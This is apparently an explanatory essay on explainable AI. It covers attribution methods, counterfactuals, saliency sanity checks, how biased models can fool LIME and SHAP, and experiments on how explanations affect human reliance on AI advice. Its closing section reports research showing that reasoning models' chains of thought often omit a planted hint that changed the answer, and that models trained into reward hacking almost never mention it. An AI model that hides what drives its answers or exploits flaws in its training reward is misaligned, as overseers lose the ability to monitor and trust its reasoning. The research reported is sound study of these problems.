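To apply this to the example, suppose each finding can move from its neutral value, 0, to its actual value, 1, and the output is 10 + 6A + 4B + 10AB. The gradient for A is 6 + 10B, which rises steadily from 6 to 16 as both findings increase together, so its average is 11. The average for B is 9. In this example, both averages match the Shapley values.

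Integrated gradients and Shapley values do not always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), the output is 1. Integrated gradients credits all of it to the first number, because that number is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values credit half to each number. Sundararajan and colleagues say it seems "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

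The choice of baseline also matters. If the baseline is black, a black pixel always gets an attribution of zero, even if the network relies on it, because its value is the same as the baseline's.

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients was the natural choice of method because it follows from a short list of reasonable rules. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it repairs the argument with four sets of rules. For each set, integrated gradients is the only method within a class of methods that satisfies all the rules. A doctor or an auditor may still need something that the rules don't guarantee.

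### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have produced a different output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a bank that refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and tells her that she would have got it with £45,000. In the two-finding example, if the hospital admits everyone with a risk above 15, the counterfactual is that without A the patient's risk would have been 14 and she would have gone home. Removing B would not have been enough, because her risk would still have been 16.

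The method needs the input *x*, the model and a target output *y′*. It searches for an altered input *x′* by solving

min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term is small when the altered input gives nearly the target output, and *d* measures how much the input has changed. In practice the program keeps raising λ until the output is close enough to the target. Wachter and colleagues recommend measuring distance by

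d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, a measure of how much feature *k* typically varies in the data. This makes changes comparable across features and favours explanations that alter only a few of them.

Wachter and colleagues show why the distance measure matters with a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score. With ordinary squared distance, the program proposed a grade average of 8.4 for one student, about twice the usual maximum, and a race of −1.0, although the data code race as 0 or 1. With the measure they recommend, and with race restricted to its two real values, the grade averages did not change and the explanations became readable. For example, one black student with an exam score of 28.0 would have had an average prediction if the student had scored 33.5 and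 been white.

That result is evidence that the model's output depends on race. For the white students in the same example, the counterfactuals changed only the exam score, though the model was the same. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn against treating a feature as irrelevant just because a counterfactual leaves it unchanged. They also point out that their method does not use cause and effect. It treats the features as independent, so a counterfactual about income holds everything else fixed, even if the applicant can only earn more by changing jobs.

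### Testing whether an explanation depends on the model

Researchers have often judged these methods by whether their explanations look right. A third of the papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed evaluated their method only with anecdotal evidence, such as a few convincing examples. This tests whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful to what the model computes. An absurd explanation may come from a faulty method or from a model that really does compute something absurd, and looking at the explanation can't show which. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to abstract rules because every experimental test they could think of had a similar problem.

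Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network. A map that explains a network should change if the network changes, and it is a serious failure if it doesn't. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this failure in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first test, they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the new maps with the old. In the second, they shuffled the labels in the training data, trained a network to memorise them with over 95 per cent accuracy, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

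Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests, and so did GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from the network's last image-processing layer. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same maps for a trained network as for one with random weights. A doctor could not have used these maps to find a fault in a network, because they barely depended on what the network had learned. They looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, which an edge detector can do without a network.

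After randomisation, the positive and negative signs in the integrated gradients maps no longer matched the originals, but the shape of the bird in one test photograph was still visible. A person who only looked at the map could have mistaken it for a real explanation. The shape remains partly because the method multiplies gradients by the input, so the input itself appears in the map.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the weight-randomisation test depend on the task. It used specially built images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation passed the test, as the plain gradient did, and highlighted the right object. Failing the test is therefore a good reason to suspect a method, but a method that fails on one kind of image may still be informative on another.

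Passing the weight-randomisation test also proves less than people sometimes claim. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduced an image classifier with built-in maps and applied the test to it. The maps changed considerably, which the paper presents as a sign that they highlight the regions the model actually uses. But the test shows only that the maps depend on the weights, and a map could depend on every weight and still highlight the wrong region.

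### Models that hide their bias

The altered copies that LIME and SHAP feed to a black box often look nothing like real data. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a dishonest developer can exploit this. They built models with a biased part, a harmless part and a detector that sends inputs resembling real records to the biased part and those resembling an explainer's altered copies to the harmless one. An auditor who runs LIME or SHAP therefore mostly sees the harmless part's output, even though the biased part is used for real people.

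Slack and colleagues tried this on records of 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The biased part decided only by race, or by gender for the loans, and the harmless part used an unrelated feature. LIME ranked the unrelated feature first for every test case in the two crime datasets and for 91 per cent of the loan applicants. For one defendant, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0.0 when the harmless part was added, and the unrelated feature had a coefficient of that size instead.

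SHAP was harder to fool than LIME. When the disguise used one unrelated feature, it removed race or gender from first place in 84 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset, but with two features it succeeded in only about 70 per cent. The models built to fool SHAP also agreed with the openly biased model on only 75 to 91 per cent of real records, while those built to fool LIME agreed on all of them.

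*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this attack. Any such defence must also work against a developer who knows about it and adapts the disguise. A simpler option is for an auditor to compare the model's outputs for different groups on real records. The disguise cannot hide the bias here, because a developer who wants a biased model needs it to be biased on real people. Wachter and colleagues recommended this before the attack existed, expecting large-scale statistical analysis to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions.

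### What an attribution cannot tell its reader

Attributions can also mislead when the developer is honest. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied people who use an attribution to work out what would happen if one feature changed a little. A loan applicant might want to know whether a higher credit score would help her, and an auditor might want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis. Their main theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, which includes SHAP and integrated gradients. Complete means that the attributions add up to

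Σ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

where E[f(X)] is the model's average output over a baseline set of cases. Linear means that if a model is a sum of separate curves, each feature's attribution depends only on its own curve.

A feature's attribution can be zero even when a small change in that feature would change the output sharply. Suppose a model uses only age, its output for a 60-year-old patient is 12 per cent, and its average output over the baseline patients is also 12 per cent. Completeness requires the attribution for age to equal the difference, 12 − 12 = 0. The attribution is zero whether the model's output is rising steeply, falling steeply or flat at age 60. It compares this patient with the baseline patients, so it doesn't show how the output would change if she were 61.

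The theorem makes this general. Suppose someone sees only the attribution and has to decide whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases. Call the probability that she recognises a falling model her sensitivity and the probability that she recognises a rising one her specificity, each for the least favourable model of that kind. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss already achieves 1/2 for both. However cleverly she reads the attribution, she has no guarantee of doing better than the coin.

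To prove this, Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, there is a model that has both. They keep the model's curve unchanged near the input and bend it further away until the average gives the chosen attribution. A model that rises near the input and one that falls there can therefore have identical attributions. The proof requires a type of model flexible enough to bend this way, such as a neural network, and a baseline with some cases outside the neighbourhood of the input. It does not apply to linear models, where attributions are reliable.

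Bilodeau and colleagues examined whether attributions fail outside this worst case, since ordinary training may never produce such awkward curves. They show that even in a very simple family of curves with random coefficients, the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time under their conditions. For each of eight standard datasets, they also trained ten neural networks and took 20 test cases. They varied one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range and checked whether the attribution had predicted how the output changed.

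SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing at whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. LIME and methods based on plain gradients could do better on simple tables of data, but every method was close to guessing on images. For anyone who uses these tools, this is stronger evidence than the theorem because it comes from ordinary networks and real data.

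Researchers do draw the kind of conclusion that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero as a sign that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival. They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model repeatedly to find out. In the two-finding example, someone who wants to know the risk without A can run the model without A and get 14. This takes few runs for one or two features, but the number grows quickly if many features could change together.

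### When methods disagree

Different methods often give conflicting explanations of the same output. Of the data scientists interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84 per cent said they had run into this in their daily work. Methods can disagree even when each works correctly, because they define an input's contribution differently. In the two-finding example, LIME assigns A 12.67, A's Shapley value is 11, and removing A lowers the output by 16. A user who sees a bar labelled "A" seldom knows which definition produced it, and someone who wants a particular answer can choose the method that gives it.

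*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more. This could reduce users' confusion, but methods that agree aren't necessarily faithful to the model. For example, SHAP and integrated gradients agree about the 60-year-old in the age-only model if they use the same baseline, but neither shows whether her risk is rising or falling.

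Disagreement can also arise between models. Suppose two blood tests carry almost the same information. One training run may produce a model that relies mainly on the first test, and another may produce an equally accurate model that relies mainly on the second. A ranking of features that is faithful to each model has to change the order of the tests, so it is not stable. A stable ranking has to be wrong about one of the models or leave the tests unordered, which makes it incomplete. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, proves more generally that when features overlap in this way, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. A computer has checked the proof, which confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumptions.

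The same preprint describes the remaining compromises, including methods that use a group of models instead of one. This can make an explanation more stable, but a patient's score comes from one model, and an average over several may not describe it. The recent work therefore confirms the earlier limits more than it removes them. After a bank retrains its model, a loan applicant may get a different reason than she did the year before, even if her circumstances and the model's accuracy haven't changed.

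### What one explained decision supports

Explanations of single decisions can still be useful if they are faithful and the user knows what they measure. For example, a doctor who learns that one blood test produced most of a high score can check whether the laboratory mixed up the samples.

An explanation can also help a person contest a decision. Wachter and colleagues see counterfactuals partly as a guide to which recorded facts to check. If the bank refused a loan because it recorded the applicant's income as £30,000, and she really earns £45,000, she has grounds to challenge the decision without understanding anything else about the model. If the counterfactual changes her race, she has evidence that race affected the output, though a court may still have to decide whether that was unlawful.

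Accident investigators can do more, because they have time. They can run the decision again and change one thing at a time, but only if the manufacturer kept the inputs and the exact version of the model. If an automated car failed to brake for a pedestrian, an investigator can brighten the image or remove a reflection and see whether the system then recognises the person. These tests avoid the problem that Bilodeau and colleagues identified, because they measure the effect of a change directly.

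An explanation of one decision is much weaker evidence about the next decision than about the one it explains. Ribeiro and colleagues state that a list which is faithful near one input need not be faithful elsewhere. In the two-finding model, A's Shapley value was 11 for the patient with both findings, and removing A would have cut the risk by 16. If the next patient has A but B is at its neutral value, A contributes only 6. The investigator faces the same limit. Once she knows that a reflection hid one pedestrian, she can recommend a repair for that fault, but she has to test the car in rain and darkness separately.

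## What people do with an explained recommendation

A decision explanation usually appears beside a recommendation that somebody has to accept or reject. In the invented hospital, the benefit depended on how often doctors overruled wrong recommendations and how often they accepted wrong ones they would otherwise have caught. Researchers have run dozens of experiments on how explanations affect such decisions. In a typical experiment, all participants judge similar cases with advice from an AI system, but only some also see explanations. The researchers then compare the participants' final decisions with the correct answers.

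*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines the terms this research uses. Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Trust differs from all three because it is an attitude. A person may distrust a system but follow it because she has no better option, or trust it and follow it when it is wrong. A questionnaire showing that people like explanations is therefore poor evidence that explanations make people safer.

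### The arithmetic of reliance

Suppose a decision has only two options, so that anyone who rejects wrong advice ends up with the right answer. Let *p* be how often the AI is right, *a* how often people accept right advice and *b* how often they accept wrong advice. Then

accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b)

Take an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time. Without explanations, people accept 80 per cent of its right advice and 60 per cent of its wrong advice. With explanations, they accept 85 per cent of the right advice and 70 per cent of the wrong advice. In every 100 cases, this happens:

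| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 64 | 68 |
| Right advice rejected | 16 | 12 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 8 | 6 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 12 | 14 |

Accuracy rises from 72 to 74 per cent, but uncaught AI errors also rise, from 12 to 14 in every 100 cases. If the hospital employs the person to catch the AI's mistakes, she is now doing that job worse despite her higher accuracy.

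This can happen because right advice is much more common than wrong advice. A change in behaviour improves accuracy whenever

p × (increase in a) > (1 − p) × (increase in b)

At *p* = 0.8, accuracy still rises when acceptance of wrong advice grows almost four times as much as acceptance of right advice. Someone who accepted all the advice without checking it would score 80 per cent, better than either group in the table. A gain in accuracy with a good AI is therefore weak evidence that explanations help people recognise its errors.

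The gain also depends on the AI staying accurate. If its accuracy drops to 60 per cent because the hospital starts to see different patients, and doctors accept its recommendations at the same rates as before, explanations slightly reduce the accuracy of the final decisions, from 64 per cent to 63 per cent.

Whether the change in the table makes patients less safe depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. With two more wrong recommendations accepted and four fewer correct ones rejected, total harm increases if accepting a wrong recommendation does more than twice as much harm as rejecting a correct one. That can't always be assumed, because a doctor who rejects a correct recommendation to admit a patient sends an ill person home, just like a doctor who accepts a wrong recommendation to discharge her. Judging safety therefore requires knowing how often doctors accept correct and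 wrong recommendations, and whether the mistakes were wrongful admissions or wrongful discharges.

### Average effects across experiments

The largest recent synthesis, Haag's *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), combined 33 studies from 27 articles and reports only accuracy. Haag measured effects in standard deviations so that results from different tasks could be compared. People who had AI advice with explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations (4,589 participants). Most of that gain comes from the advice itself. They did better than people who had AI advice without explanations by only 0.09 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16; 7,706 participants).

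In one 2026 experiment on used-car prices, individual scores had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points. There, 0.52 standard deviations is about six percentage points of accuracy, and 0.09 is about one.

Even the one point may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from unclear random assignment or from researchers excluding participants afterwards. The added benefit of explanations was 0.28 in the high-risk studies and 0.05 in the low-risk ones, where it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In an earlier meta-analysis of only nine articles, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) estimated the benefit at 0.07, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30. Four more years of experiments have made the estimate more precise but changed it little.

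The average effect is small, but the effect in a particular study may be large in either direction. Schemmer and colleagues expected the true effect in another study to lie between −0.59 and 0.74, based on the spread in their data. The kind of explanation doesn't seem to account for this variation. Haag found effects of 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for explanations that show similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but the differences could easily be due to chance. Haag suggests that how well an explanation fits the task matters more than its type, but could not test several other possible causes of the variation, such as the AI's accuracy, because too few studies reported them or the studies were too similar.

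Feedback may account for some of the variation. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies from a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Their baseline is harder to beat than Haag's, because they compare the person and the AI together with whichever of the two does better alone. A negative result therefore means that one of them would have done better alone.

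When participants had explanations but never learned the correct answers, the result was clearly negative, at −0.31 (95 per cent credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). When they had explanations and also learned the answers, it was 0.30, but the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. Feedback made no clear difference for participants who had no explanations. One possible reason is that people can learn from explanations when they also get feedback. They may discover, for example, that the AI tends to be wrong when it relies heavily on a particular feature, and start to overrule it in those cases.

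The −0.31 doesn't mean that explanations lowered performance by that amount, because the comparison is with the better party alone, not with unexplained advice. The evidence about feedback is also weak. Only ten of the 74 studies gave any, and none assigned it at random, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. The pattern held when Berger and colleagues included other study characteristics in the analysis, but unrecorded differences could still explain it.

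Berger and colleagues think that the experiments underestimate what people can achieve with AI. In the typical study, participants judged about 30 cases in one session, without practice, whereas doctors work with the same system for months. But doctors may get much worse feedback than participants in a laboratory do. A patient who deteriorates at home may go to a different hospital, and the doctor who discharged her may never hear about it. Feedback can even support a mistake. If a cautious doctor admits an asthmatic patient with a low pneumonia score and the patient recovers in intensive care, the low score will seem to have been right.

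### Written explanations and wrong advice

Language models can supply a fluent written reason with every recommendation. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how these explanations affect people's decisions. The 320 participants each decided 20 cases, using a table of facts about each person to predict either whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o supplied a prediction for each case. A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction, and the others also saw a written explanation in neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive language. After each case, participants learned whether their decision was correct.

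The explanations made no detectable difference to accuracy, but they made people follow the AI more often, most clearly when the wording was neutral. In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. People who read explanations were worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones than people who saw only the prediction, who were fairly good at it.

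All the participants received feedback, so the experiment cannot show what feedback contributes, but it does show that explanations and feedback together are not enough, at least over 20 cases. The task may have been poorly suited to explanations. A paragraph arguing that a student will fail because he rarely studies repeats a fact from the table and gives the reader nothing new to check. GPT-4o was already old when the experiment finished, but Marusich and colleagues compared its explanations with those of newer models and do not expect that newer models would have changed the results much.

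*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports the acceptance rates needed for the arithmetic. The researchers asked 240 people with some experience of used cars to judge whether the asking prices in 16 advertisements were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1, a later OpenAI model, gave advice based on the photographs and technical details. Three car experts had decided the correct answers, and the researchers chose advertisements so that the AI's advice was correct for 75 per cent of them. Half the participants saw a written explanation with the advice.

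Explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. Participants overruled 40.0 per cent of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them. In the formula, these rates give an accuracy of 62.4 per cent without explanations and 65.4 per cent with them, compared with 75 per cent for agreeing with the AI every time. Cases in which participants accepted wrong advice rose from 15.0 to 15.6 per cent of the total. Only the change for right advice is statistically significant. Each participant saw only about four pieces of wrong advice, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction on how often they overruled it. The experiment does show that accuracy improved because people agreed with the AI more often.

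Mishra and colleagues also tested a different kind of openness by showing half the participants what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone, as well as its overall advice. These participants accepted more of the right advice (74.7 per cent instead of 69.8) but overruled less of the wrong advice (35.8 per cent instead of 41.9). Both differences were statistically significant. Accuracy rose by about two percentage points, which was not significant, and the share of cases in which participants failed to overrule wrong advice rose from about 14.5 to 16 per cent. These results are very close to those in the invented example.

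The effect appeared only when the two separate assessments agreed. When they disagreed, participants behaved as if they had not seen them. The researchers had chosen the advertisements so that the overall advice was no more likely to be right when the assessments agreed, but participants took agreement as confirmation. Outside the laboratory, agreement may be a useful sign, in which case people would be partly right to respond to it. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and telling users what a conflict means for the reliability of the advice.

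### Explanations that people can check

Some experiments have found large benefits from explanations. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested professionals on tasks like those in their own jobs. At a Siemens factory, workers from one shift inspected 200 images of electronic products for faults such as missing components. All of them saw a picture of a faultless product and a score from the AI between 0 (certainly defective) and 100 (certainly faultless). A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap marking where the AI had located a possible fault.

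| Factory workers | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Defective products found | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Right predictions accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of defective products a worker rejects and the share of good products she approves. The heatmaps made workers better at both accepting right predictions and overruling wrong ones, so the improvement didn't come only from agreeing with the AI more. The workers took about five seconds per image with or without a heatmap. Almost three-quarters of those with heatmaps did better than the AI did alone. The study used many images but only about 48 workers.

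The task made the explanations unusually easy to check. If the heatmap marks a corner of a circuit board, the worker can compare it with the same corner in the picture of the faultless product. If the two match, the AI is probably wrong. Senoner and colleagues did not test heatmaps without the reference picture, so it is uncertain how much the picture contributed.

They ran a similar experiment with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1 to 83.8 per cent. The radiologists accepted more right predictions (82.1 per cent instead of 72.4) but overruled fewer wrong ones (50.8 per cent instead of 57.7). A radiologist has no picture of the same chest without a lesion, so although the heatmap shows her where to look, she still has to decide whether the shadow there is a lesion.

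Here the lower rate of overruling did not lead to more missed lesions, as both groups of radiologists found 90.4 per cent of them. Balanced accuracy averages the results for images with and without lesions, so the improvement must have come from images without them. The published figures imply that radiologists cleared about 77 per cent of these with heatmaps and 68 per cent without. Patients would have had fewer unnecessary follow-up tests and the same chance of a missed lesion. This benefit could be fragile, because the AI alone found only 71.4 per cent of the lesions, and radiologists who gradually came to accept more of its advice would eventually miss more.

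Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that the same kind of explanation can work for one task and not another. One set of participants solved abstract visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern. Another answered logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. In both experiments, the AI was right 60 per cent of the time and each group had 20 people.

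On the visual puzzles, explanations written by a language model did not improve accuracy beyond what people achieved with the AI's answer alone. People who read them accepted 84.2 per cent of the AI's right answers but corrected only 16.2 per cent of its wrong ones, the lowest rate of any group, although the differences between groups were not quite significant. On the logic questions, written explanations raised accuracy from 48.5 to 72.5 per cent. Acceptance of right answers rose from 62.5 to 89.2 per cent, and correction of wrong answers rose from 27.5 to 47.5 per cent. (Both tasks offered more than two options, so correcting an error meant finding the right answer as well as rejecting the wrong one.)

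A reader can check a logical argument line by line against the text of the question. A description of a visual pattern is harder to check, because she has to match words to shapes and work out the rule herself. This fits earlier research, which Mishra and colleagues summarise as showing that people's reliance depends more on whether they can verify a claim themselves than on whether it comes with an explanation.

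One result fits this account less well. Cohen and colleagues gave another group explanations of the logic questions by human experts, which participants should also have been able to check, but accuracy reached only 55.5 per cent. Participants rated the language model's explanations as clearer, which may explain the difference. The groups were small, and the paper prints the same test statistic for accuracy and for error correction, so one of them may be a mistake. Somebody should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it. Even with the best explanations, participants failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

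### Decision explanations and model explanations for users

Most of these experiments explained single decisions, but an explanation can instead describe how the model works in general. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, compared the two approaches by reanalysing data from 242 people who had judged loan or job applications with an AI's help. When the AI was right, people who saw decision explanations were more likely to decide correctly. The fitted rates of correct decisions were about 59 per cent with decision explanations and 49 per cent with general ones when the AI had expressed low confidence, and about 81 and 73 per cent when it had expressed high confidence.

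Cau and Spano measured need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong and expressed low confidence, decision explanations reduced overreliance among people with a low need for cognition and increased it among people with a high one. Perhaps people with a high need for cognition put more effort into making sense of a bad reason. The finding comes from only 133 decisions and was barely significant.

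The comparison is also less clear-cut than it sounds, because the "model-centric" explanations in the loan experiment were Anchor rules, which state the conditions under which one prediction would stay the same. These rules explain single decisions, so only the 96 people in the job experiment could have seen an account of the whole model. The reanalysis also left out people who had no explanations, so it can't show whether either kind was better than none.

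*Knowing (Not) to Know* reports a stronger test of model explanations, in experiments with 149 German estate agents and 200 finance and insurance professionals. The estate agents predicted the listing prices of apartments, and the finance professionals predicted whether borrowers would repay their loans. A randomly chosen group first studied plots of how each feature affected the AI's predictions overall, along with three examples. For each case, all participants chose whether to make the prediction themselves or delegate it to the AI. They received no feedback along the way and saw the AI's predictions only at the end.

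Participants who had studied the plots judged their own ability more accurately, delegated more often and made better choices about when to delegate. The effect occurred mainly when the plots showed that the AI reasoned differently from the participant, which made overconfident people less sure of themselves. The model explanation worked by teaching people about their own limits, without changing how well they understood the AI.

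A person who delegates a case hands it over before she sees the output, so she has no chance to catch an error in it. In the formula, *a* and *b* are both 1 for every delegated case, so safety depends entirely on delegating the right cases. The estate agents benefited from doubting themselves when the AI disagreed with them, but the same reaction could be dangerous with the pneumonia model. A doctor who saw that the model treats asthma as a sign of low risk might decide that she had overestimated the danger and leave asthmatic patients to the model, even though the model was wrong. *Knowing (Not) to Know* acknowledges that explanations can encourage overreliance if they lower people's confidence where their own judgement was sound.

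### Designs that reduce overreliance

Experts have a better chance of noticing an error because they know things that an explanation can contradict, but expertise alone doesn't solve the problem. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, so most of the evidence may underestimate what professionals can do. Senoner and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier research. But the radiologists in their own study were experts, and they overruled fewer wrong predictions when they had heatmaps. The factory workers had both expertise and an explanation that was easy to check, so their experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

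Another approach is to make people decide before they see the AI's advice or its explanation. This is one form of cognitive forcing, a group of designs that interrupt automatic agreement. According to Mishra and colleagues, earlier research found that cognitive forcing reduces overreliance but takes more effort. A doctor who must commit to a diagnosis before seeing each recommendation makes that extra effort for every patient, including the great majority for whom the advice is right.

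In one experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 participants first answered a visual puzzle on their own, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. They could change their answer at each stage.

| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Participants became more accurate when they saw the AI's answer, but no more confident. The explanation raised their confidence without improving accuracy. Their accuracy stayed far below the 76 per cent that the researchers had told them to expect from the AI. Participants who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to a conflicting one from the AI. Each extra point of confidence cut the odds of switching by about 42 per cent.

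Committing to an answer can therefore protect people from wrong advice but also stop them from accepting right advice, so both *b* and *a* fall in the formula. If the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, *b* has to fall more than four times as much as *a* for accuracy to improve. A hospital might accept a loss of accuracy if missed AI errors are the main danger. Cohen and colleagues had no comparison group that skipped the first answer, so they could not measure the size of either effect.

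Letting people choose when to see an explanation requires less effort, but Cau and Spano report that explanations on request did not significantly reduce overreliance in an earlier experiment. *Knowing (Not) to Know* cites Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) for the risk that explanations overload people with information.

Designers can also tell people how likely the AI is to be right. On the visual puzzles, people who saw the AI's probability for each option corrected 37.5 per cent of its errors, the highest rate of any group, though again the differences between groups were not quite significant. On the logic questions, people who saw probabilities were 47.0 per cent accurate, about the same as those who saw only the AI's answer. A probability helps people catch errors only if it tends to be lower when the AI is wrong. In the loan and job experiments, a high stated confidence nearly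 tripled the odds that people would decide correctly when the AI was right, but it is probably just as persuasive when the AI is wrong.

Raees and Papangelis looked at a range of such measures across their 22 experiments. They counted positive effects on appropriate reliance in seven, negative effects in five and no explicit effect in six.

An organisation could also use the AI's confidence to decide which cases a person handles. Cohen and colleagues calculated what would have happened on the visual puzzles if the AI had decided whenever its best option was clearly more probable than its second best, and the participant had decided the rest. Accuracy would have been 69.5 per cent instead of 60.5, but this policy would have corrected only 31.2 per cent of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5 per cent when people judged every case. Uncorrected AI errors would have risen from 25 to about 27.5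 per cent of all cases, and no person would have looked at the ones the AI made with confidence.

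## Explanations that a language model writes about its own answer

In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote both the predictions and the explanations. A language model can explain its answer by writing more text, without a separate method such as LIME or SHAP. This takes little extra computation, and anyone can read the result, but nothing in the process checks whether the text describes what the model computed.

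### Text before the answer and text after it

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates each token from all the text so far, including what it has just written. Given a question *q*, it may write a chain of thought *c*, in which it works through the problem, then an answer *a*, and then a justification *e*. The probability of the whole text is

P(c, a, e | q) = P(c | q) × P(a | q, c) × P(e | q, c, a)

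The answer term contains the chain of thought *c*, so a different *c* can lead to a different answer. It doesn't contain the justification *e*, because the model writes *e* after giving its answer. If a doctor asks a model whether to admit a patient and then asks why, the second reply is a post-hoc explanation.

For hard problems, the chain of thought can be a necessary part of the computation. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is true of transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer passes information through its layers in one direction, so a result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes it down and then reads it. Any calculation with enough consecutive steps therefore has to go through the text, much as people write down intermediate results in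 long multiplication.

Neither kind of text has to be faithful. The answer term also contains *q*, so the model may take its answer directly from the question and write a chain of thought that doesn't affect it. The chain may also leave out some of what affected the answer. For example, if the doctor's question mentions that a senior colleague would send the patient home, that remark could tip the model towards discharge while its reasoning discusses only the patient's age and temperature. A justification is even less constrained to be accurate, since a model that has learned from human writing can supply the reasons people usually give for such a decision, whether or not they affected this one.

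Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought by cutting it short or inserting mistakes and seeing whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues (2023) did this with Anthropic's Claude models and found that the effect varied substantially from task to task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also inserts errors and links the chain of thought's influence to the difficulty of the task. But a chain of thought can influence the answer and still omit another influence on it. Researchers can detect such omissions only if they know one of the true causes in advance.

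### The hint test

The usual way to arrange this is to plant the cause:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep only the cases where the answer changed to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of those chains of thought acknowledge the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced cases in which the model's explanation acknowledges the hint. The two prompts differ only in the hint, so the hint very probably changed the answer, whatever the model wrote.

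In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six kinds of hint to two reasoning models, which are language models trained to write long chains of thought. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. They also studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the way training scores its answers. When training led models to use the hints more, their reasoning mentioned the hints in less than 2 per cent of cases.

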